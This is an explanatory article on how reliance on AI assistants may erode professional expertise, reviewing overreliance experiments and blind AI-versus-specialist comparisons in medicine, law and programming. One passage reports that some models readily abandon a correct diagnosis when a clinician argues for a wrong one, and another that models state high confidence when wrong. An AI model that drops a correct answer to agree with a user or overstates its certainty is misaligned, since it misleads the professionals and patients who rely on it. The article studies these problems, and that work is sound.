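# Reliance on AI answers and the erosion of human expertise

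## What does it mean for expertise to erode?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in writing. Most people use them through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve applying or producing specialised knowledge, now ask these assistants many of the questions they once took to a colleague, a reference work or a specialist. A physician might ask about a drug interaction, a programmer about an error message, or a lawyer about a filing deadline. Training in AI has not kept pace with this use. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% reported using AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI.

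People who can easily get good answers from AI may stop acquiring or maintaining the ability to produce and judge such answers themselves. "Erosion" covers several different losses, and evidence of one is often of little use in assessing the others.

### What an expert has besides information

Drawing on the sociology of knowledge, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe expertise as a capacity to assess credibility, relevance and uncertainty, which people learn from others in the same practice. If so, people could lose expertise even when a machine supplies the facts.

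Much of this capacity is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes how medical students first learn disease categories as explicit statements. With practice, these become habits of perception that shape what a physician notices before deliberate reasoning begins. Experts can also handle cases that fit no category. *Deskilling dilemma*, an article on AI in medicine, calls the ability to apply knowledge in unfamiliar and ambiguous situations "adaptive expertise" and warns of clinicians who excel only in tightly defined, well-supported ones.

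An expert also has a fair idea of how likely a given judgement is to be wrong, which beginners mostly lack. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. This weakness matters more when an AI supplies the answers, because the user has to decide which to check. Liu and colleagues, as reported by Cottingham (2026), propose that some learners will never find out when to trust an AI's output and when to verify it.

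Finally, experts answer to a profession, which sets standards and can discipline members who fall below them. They still answer to it when they use AI. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) expect clinicians to ensure that any AI tool in routine use has regulatory approval, in the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. But a professional's signature is reassuring only if the signer could have caught a mistake. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident (a physician in specialist training) who had a "flawless" AI-written note but struggled to explain its reasoning.

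### Four different losses

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Accountants at one firm discovered such a loss only when the firm gave up the software that had been doing part of their work. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) traces an older sense of the word to Harry Braverman's 1974 work, where it means breaking up jobs into standardised tasks that demand less expertise. A job can be deskilled in Braverman's sense some time before the worker loses the skill.

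*Never-skilling* means that a beginner never learns a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of trainee physicians who always let an AI draw up the first list of possible diagnoses, and compares them to someone learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Natali and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". Medical writers often add "mis-skilling", which means learning something false from faulty AI output. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together. Of the three, never-skilling has the least evidence in medical training. Tsim and colleagues found a conceptual model of the risk but no empirical study.

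A profession can end up with fewer skilled members even if no individual loses any skill. Suppose a hospital employs ten pathologists who can all read tissue slides unaided. Four retire, and their successors can read slides only with software. The hospital still has ten pathologists, and nobody lost the skill while working there, but only six can now read slides unaided.

A society can lose the means to check claims. A parent who read that two common medicines were dangerous together could once check with a pharmacist, a printed handbook and a public forum, which were more or less independent. If the pharmacist now asks a chat assistant, the handbook's editors draft entries with the same one, and the forum has gone quiet, the remaining sources will agree whether or not the claim is true. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that AI systems merge searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation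 in a single interface, which leaves fewer places where a person might notice a problem. There may still be plenty of skilled pharmacists at this point, but their independent judgement no longer reaches the public.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still directing the task oneself, as people do with a shopping list or a calculator. Deskilling is one possible result. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that writing, numeracy and computing often reorganised mental work rather than weakening it. They argue that generative AI differs because it also evaluates evidence and recommends actions, which is work that experts do. Their argument is based on what the tools do, and it needs measurements to support it.

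### Performance and learning

Measurements of expertise need to distinguish learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. Either can improve without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without reward, and the rats showed little sign of learning it. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had received food throughout, which showed that they had been learning during the unrewarded days.

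People can perform better during practice yet learn less. In 1979, Shea and Morgan had people practise three patterns of arm movement, 18 times each. One group finished each pattern before starting the next, while the other practised all three in random order. The first group was faster during practice, but ten days later the random-order group did better overall, and by a wide margin when the test itself mixed the patterns.

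Fan (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In Fan's notation, K0 is a person's unaided capability before a period of AI use, and K1 is their unaided capability afterwards. Both measure *unaided performance*, how well someone does without the AI, and should include tests after a delay and on new problems. The change in skill is K1 − K0. Fan keeps it strictly separate from Y, the immediate output that the person and AI produce together.

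To illustrate how much these can differ, suppose two people review contracts with an AI's help for six months and are scored on the number of faulty clauses they find out of 100.

| | Unaided, before (K0) | With AI, month 1 | With AI, month 6 | Unaided, after (K1) | Unaided, had they worked six months without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewer | 80 | 88 | 95 | 72 | 80 |
| Beginner | 20 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 55 |

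The employer sees the two middle columns, in which everything improves. The experienced reviewer has nevertheless been deskilled, losing eight points of unaided skill (K1 − K0 = 72 − 80 = −8). The beginner has gained five points but would have gained 35 through ordinary practice. A before-and-after test is enough to reveal the reviewer's loss, but detecting the beginner's never-skilling requires a comparison with similar people who learned without the AI.

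Real data rarely include all these columns. Fan observes that AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but do not measure K0 or K1, while the experiments that do measure unaided skill involve at most about a thousand people each. Fan concludes that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that people already at work are often more capable with AI but may be less capable without it than they were before, and that the field evidence for this possible decline is thin and contested.

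### Why effort builds skill

Memory theory offers a good reason to expect the gap between assisted output and unaided skill. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish two properties of anything in memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, and storage strength is how firmly it connects with other things the person knows. Performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. Practice adds little storage strength when something is already as accessible as it can be, so some forgetting gives practice a chance to build more.

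Some obstacles therefore help people learn. Bjork and Bjork call them *desirable difficulties*: spreading out study sessions, mixing different kinds of problem, varying the conditions of practice, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Rohrer and Taylor taught students to calculate the volumes of unfamiliar solids, either one shape at a time or in mixed order. The students who took one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but a week later they solved 20% of new problems, while the mixed-order group solved 63%.

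The generation effect is the finding that bears most directly on chat assistants. People benefit more in the long term from producing an answer, a solution or a procedure than from being shown one. Learners who look up something they could have worked out lose that benefit, and they may not notice. When Kornell and Bjork taught people to recognise the styles of twelve painters, most participants believed they had learned better from seeing one painter's works in a row, but most had learned more from seeing different painters' works mixed together.

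Difficulty does not always help people learn, and Bjork and Bjork note that it becomes undesirable if learners lack the background to overcome it. A new programmer who has no idea what an error message refers to may gain more from an explanation than from another hour spent on the problem. Fan infers that an assistant that does the effortful parts of a task by default also removes the opportunities for learning. The inference is plausible, but it rests on experiments with word lists, arm movements and geometry problems. Experiments with AI itself have found both gains and losses in unaided skill.

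### Bainbridge's ironies

Practice also matters for people who are already skilled. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human operator, who in practice has to monitor the machine and take over when it isn't working.

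An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that have gone unused. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so a once experienced operator who has spent years watching the system "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge fades as well, because efficient recall depends on frequent use. Yet the operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than an ordinary day's work. Bainbridge also foresaw that later generations of operators would lack the experience that the first supervisors of automated plants had gained by running them by hand.

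Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A deeper problem is that if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

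Not all of this applies to chat assistants. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a lawyer can spend an afternoon on a doubtful answer, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit was for watching displays on which little happens, not for reading text the reader has just asked for. The argument about practice applies much better. If an assistant handles the ordinary cases, the professional is left with the ones it gets wrong and has less and less recent experience of ordinary cases to judge them by.

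### When losing a skill matters

Few people can still calculate a square root by hand, and this has done little harm. Calculators give the right answer and are always within reach. Anyone who doubts the result can multiply it by itself, which does not require the lost skill. Losing a skill is harmless when the tool that replaces it is reliable, the tool is available whenever the task comes up, and nobody needs the skill to check the tool's answers.

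A tool has to be reliable in the cases where a mistake would do serious harm. One that is right 99 times in 100 may still not be reliable enough if the remaining case is the dangerous one. Availability matters more when the work can't wait. Bainbridge advised letting a plant shut down automatically if shutting it down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to stay under control. An accountant who loses an assistant for a day can often postpone a tax return, but a physician in an emergency department has to treat the patient right away.

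The need to check AI answers is the hardest condition to avoid. AI models change between versions, so someone has to keep checking their reliability. When only people with a skill can tell good answers from bad ones, as with many diagnoses or legal opinions, losing the skill also means losing the ability to tell whether the tool is still reliable.

The test can give different results for one person and for a profession. A physician can safely forget how to read an electrocardiogram unaided if enough colleagues still know how, but it would not be safe for the whole profession to forget. The result can also depend on experience. Tsim and colleagues consider it harmless for trainees to delegate the formatting of a discharge summary once they have mastered it, but harmful to delegate the summary's clinical reasoning. They add that routine work such as entering orders and reviewing results is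 more valuable for learning than people recognize. A senior physician may lose nothing by delegating that work, but a trainee may miss practice that would have developed their clinical judgement.

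## How often do people follow an AI answer that is wrong?

Researchers use the term *overreliance* for accepting an AI's wrong answer when one could have recognised or discovered the error. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. To measure either mistake, experimenters need to know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves.

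### Puzzles with a chatbot set to err

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, some in a university laboratory and some online. The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind at once but is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could use or ignore a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) next to the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

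In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

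The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people are already inclined to give, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. People who were struggling may also have been more likely to consult it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm because it is based on randomly assigned groups and includes puzzles that people answered without consulting the chatbot.

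The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Participants under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct answers from a chatbot can therefore more than make up for a lack of time, but wrong ones further reduce the already low accuracy of people in a hurry.

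In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they asked for the AI's answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often. People can evidently judge answers better when they are rewarded for accuracy and can see their mistakes. The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show which of the two helped. That matters in practice because many professionals learn only much later, if at all, whether an answer was right.

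Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", as opposed to cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the task. Pooling their three experiments, they look at the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, and classify 73.2% of them as surrender. They base this classification only on the person's final answer, so someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

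An AI answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which a model trained mainly on text is unlikely to know. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask a chatbot declined 6%. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and more than doubled average confidence. Gaining or losing ten cents per answer made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it. The researchers chose the model because it would get these questions wrong, and newer models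 often got most of them right, so the experiments don't measure how often people will encounter wrong answers.

Results like these apply only partly to experts. Random assignment makes it clear that a chatbot's wrong answer can draw people away from a right one they would otherwise have found, and there is no obvious reason why professionals should be immune. The rates are harder to generalize, because few working professionals use an assistant that is wrong half the time, and participants had good reason to expect GPT-4o to solve a short puzzle. Unlike participants in a single session of puzzles, a dermatologist can compare an answer with thousands of remembered patients, is responsible for the outcome, and may use the same assistant long enough to learn where it fails.

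### Forty-six physicians and an assistant that cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians in their own field. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant, CORA, along with passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, and the physicians never learned which ones were.

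Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with CORA. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To see how well they used the advice, one has to know who was right at the start. Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to work this out:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
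| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

Advice could improve the outcome in the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and could do harm in the 48 where only the physician was. Two measures, which Chanda and colleagues take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, cover these two groups:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. The physicians switched in 110 of 171 cases, so RAIR = 110/171 = 64.3%.
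- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. The physicians kept it in 31 of 48 cases, so RSR = 31/48 = 64.6%.

Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always deferred to the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. Simpler measures cannot distinguish these people from a discerning user. For example, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes switch fraction, which measures how often people change their answer to the AI's but counts good and bad changes equally.

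The physicians were thus fairly discerning, but they abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases, or about a third. (In the other six harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, and the physician changed it anyway.) Their behaviour differed sharply according to what they thought of the citations:

| | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
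|---|---|---|
| No citation judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one judged supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported the AI's answer were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed, but they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can appear to support a wrong answer if, for example, it discusses the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations, which are meant to help users check an answer, can become a substitute for checking it.

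That conclusion is based on 23 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found the answer convincing and then read the passage generously. To settle this, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random to right and wrong answers.

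### Should the physicians have deferred more?

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%). Its accuracy was also 87.5% on the 192 questions for which three physicians judged whether the citations supported its answer. It correctly answered 143 of the 154 questions whose citations a majority of the physicians approved (92.9%) and 25 of the other 38 (65.8%).

CORA alone therefore did better than the physicians did with its help. If they had copied every answer, they would have got 36 more questions right. They would have lost the 31 cases in which they rightly resisted, but gained the 61 in which they had rejected a correction and avoided the six needless changes. Their scepticism about answers they judged unsupported by any citation protected them from nearly all the wrong ones, but it led to more errors than it prevented. When only one of them was right about such a question, it was CORA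 in 50 cases and the physician in 25.

It can therefore be sensible to follow an adviser with a much better record than one's own, even though this will sometimes lead to a mistake. The physicians had no information about CORA's record, so their caution is hard to fault too. Average accuracy is also an incomplete standard, because it counts missing a melanoma the same as choosing the second-best cream for eczema, and a record on exam questions may not hold for real patients.

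The physicians' own knowledge still had value. If they had accepted every right answer from CORA and kept every right answer of their own, they would have scored 692 out of 736, or 94.0%. That is 48 more than CORA scored alone, because in 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong. A profession that lost its unaided skill would lose these correct answers, even if it still deferred to AI sensibly.

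CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that hospitals can run on their own computers. It is considerably weaker than the best models of late 2026. Scout with retrieval answered about 87% of the larger question set correctly, from which the researchers drew their sample, while GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, answered 93.0% correctly. A better assistant would make fewer errors, so physicians would get less practice spotting them, and those who kept their own answer in a disagreement would more often be wrong. The study cannot show whether physicians would resist a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

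Several trials have found that physicians failed to make full use of an AI's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' scores in two trials published in 2025 and 2026, but physicians with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

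### Experiments on other professionals

Physicians trained to use AI still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of its suggestions were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3%, while the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because every physician could consult AI suggestions, the trial cannot separate the harm of bad suggestions from the loss of good ones. A physician who ignored the deliberate errors might still have scored lower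 than one who received the right answer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying from the AI. They could barely tell the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These comparisons would probably have revealed wholesale copying, but could easily have missed a busy physician occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion.

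Programmers often miss errors even when reviewing short pieces of code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on simple functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In one example, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The AI's assertion should only avoid comparing an entry with itself, but it skips all pairs with equal values, so it wrongly rejects a list in which the same number appears twice. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in judging both kinds. Unlike in a hurried code review, the functions were small and the programmers knew that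 their task was to judge.

The effect of AI on programmers also seems to depend on experience. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers debugging with and without an AI. Overall, those without it solved more tasks correctly. Novices did much better with the AI, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. The models tested are more than a year old, so the balance may have shifted.

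In law, the most visible evidence comes from the courts. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases in which AI-drafted submissions contained invented sources. Some of the submissions came from lawyers and some from people representing themselves. Judges have made similar mistakes. *Due Processing*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated outcomes. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, so these are clear examples of overreliance. But they can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many lawyers caught an invented case before filing, or how many filings used AI.

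### What makes people defer

How often people follow a wrong AI answer can depend heavily on the form of the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, some physicians saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses and others saw a standard answer. When the AI's first choice was wrong, 63% to 80% of those who saw the list followed it, compared with 25% to 31% of those who saw the standard answer.

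Longer explanations also raised users' confidence in answers in experiments with older models, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate (Smyth, 2024, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*). Among Kaufman and Murali's programmers, explanations did not improve accuracy overall, but poor ones raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

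*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether the fluent, assured language of generative AI increases automation bias. Many writers plausibly argue that fluency is to blame because people mistake well-written text for well-founded text. In a related experiment on tone, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style, which was wrong on half of the questions. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm.

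*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models often express certainty when they are wrong, and that users tend to rely on them too much. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chat assistants on Indian contract law and counted the wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This "high-confidence error rate" was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These differences suggest that users who learn to discount one assistant's confidence could still be misled by another's.

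Citations increase trust even among people who have no special knowledge of the subject. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Participants trusted random citations less than valid ones, so at least some of them must have looked at the citations. Experts do not necessarily check citations more carefully. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed an AI that answers scholarly questions, and only one checked the citations without first finding a mistake.

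People may also be reassured when an assistant agrees with them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that some models readily dropped a correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for a wrong one. If a physician mentions a suspected diagnosis before asking for a second opinion, the model may just repeat it.

The user's own knowledge offers some protection against wrong AI answers. The clearest figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build trust. A real and very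 accurate system can mislead specialists much less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an image model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those, pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Both studies concern images, which specialists can examine for themselves, but a physician who asks a chat assistant about an unfamiliar drug may have nothing to compare the answer with.

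Experts are also more likely to dismiss good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Experts might therefore ignore the adviser that works best for novices.

Attitudes to AI are a less consistent predictor of whether people follow a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more of it, regardless of their general attitude to AI.

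People vary widely in how much they check AI answers. Yazan and colleagues let participants search the web freely and recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others none, and the decision depended more on their prior trust in chatbots than on the answer itself. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with an AI that gave them planted misinformation. Those who caught more of it tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted, while those who caught less copied whole passages and kept returning to the AI's text. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the AI about it, then accepted it anyway.

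People may not notice when an AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They knew it had changed their minds, but they could not reliably tell whether it had helped.

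## Are AI answers more current and more balanced than a specialist's?

Whether it is sensible to defer to an AI depends partly on what a specialist would have said instead. An answer is accurate if what it states is true, current if it takes account of the latest evidence and rules, and balanced if it gives rival expert positions weight in proportion to the evidence for each. A urologist who tells a patient that surgery can cure early prostate cancer is accurate, but the answer is out of date if a recent trial has changed the odds, and unbalanced if it leaves out radiotherapy. Specialists also make mistakes, fall behind and have interests of their own, so an AI's failings are hard to judge without putting the same questions to specialists.

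### Blind comparisons in medicine

One of the more realistic medical comparisons uses the records of emergency patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) covers 76 cases from a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who supervise others) and OpenAI's o1 listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, as more information became available. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and for most lists they said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

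| | On arrival | After seeing the emergency physician | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. By admission it was less than three points ahead of the better physician, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and the graders agreed on a list's score only 54% of the time. The model and the physicians worked from text alone, whereas a physician at the bedside can also see how ill the patient looks. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions often depend less on the exact diagnosis than on who needs treatment first and where to send them. On the other hand, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

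The 2024 preprint of this study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had a bolder title than the published paper. A commentary published with the paper warned that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

A much larger gap appeared on five written cases about how to manage a patient. An early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The Substack writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. Scoring may explain part of it, because graders in such tests often award a point for each relevant item mentioned, which favours longer answers. A physician who gives a colleague two correct sentences would lose points. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?*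 (2026) applied 41,180 criteria to the AI summaries that Google shows for medical searches. About 70% of the criteria described something the answer should include, and 30% something it should leave out.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, has also outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results from HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks that OpenAI assembled. The physicians scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 36.1. One drawback is that OpenAI designed the test on which its own product came first. However, it deliberately included more of the tasks that were difficult for its recent models, which should have lowered their scores.

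Part of the AI's advantage in such ratings comes from its manner. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters scored answers to questions from people with diabetes who wear glucose monitors. The AI averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy, then for how easily a patient could act on the answer. Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each group. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to patients who had left hospital. Physicians who didn't know the source rated every AI system above their colleagues, but the gap was narrower for accuracy (2.45 for the researchers' own system and 2.28 for the physicians), and several individual AI answers were less accurate than the physician's.

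The result can also depend on who is judging. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) asked eye doctors to choose between an answer from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, and one from the physician who had written up the case. Residents preferred the AI in 67% of comparisons, but consultants, the most senior group, did so in only 36%. Senior doctors may notice flaws that trainees miss, or they may prefer answers written the way they would write them. The first explanation would be worrying, because the doctors who preferred the AI most often would also be the least able to judge its answers.

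Specialists can still outperform AI when they write carefully about their own field. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists each summarised the research on one question, and the group then ranked those summaries against ones from three AI models. The specialists' summaries ranked highest on every measure. However, the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the judges correctly told human from AI writing 64% of the time, so a preference for human work may have affected the rankings.

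### Blind comparisons in law

Lawyers have run similar tests on questions that often have no single right answer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contract-law professors from US law schools wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors wrote, with about three minutes for each and no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, answered all 40 at a similar length. The professors then read pairs of unsigned answers and picked the one from each pair that they would rather give a student.

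The AI answers won about 75% of comparisons with a professor's answer, and every judge preferred the AI more often than not. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The harm rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. The best professors therefore did about as well as the AI, but a student can't choose to be taught only by them.

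The AI did nearly as well on hypothetical cases and policy questions as on recalling the law, so its advantage did not come only from memory. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the preference. The time limit is a more serious problem, because giving professors three minutes and no books resembles a conversation after class but shows little about what they could write in an afternoon.

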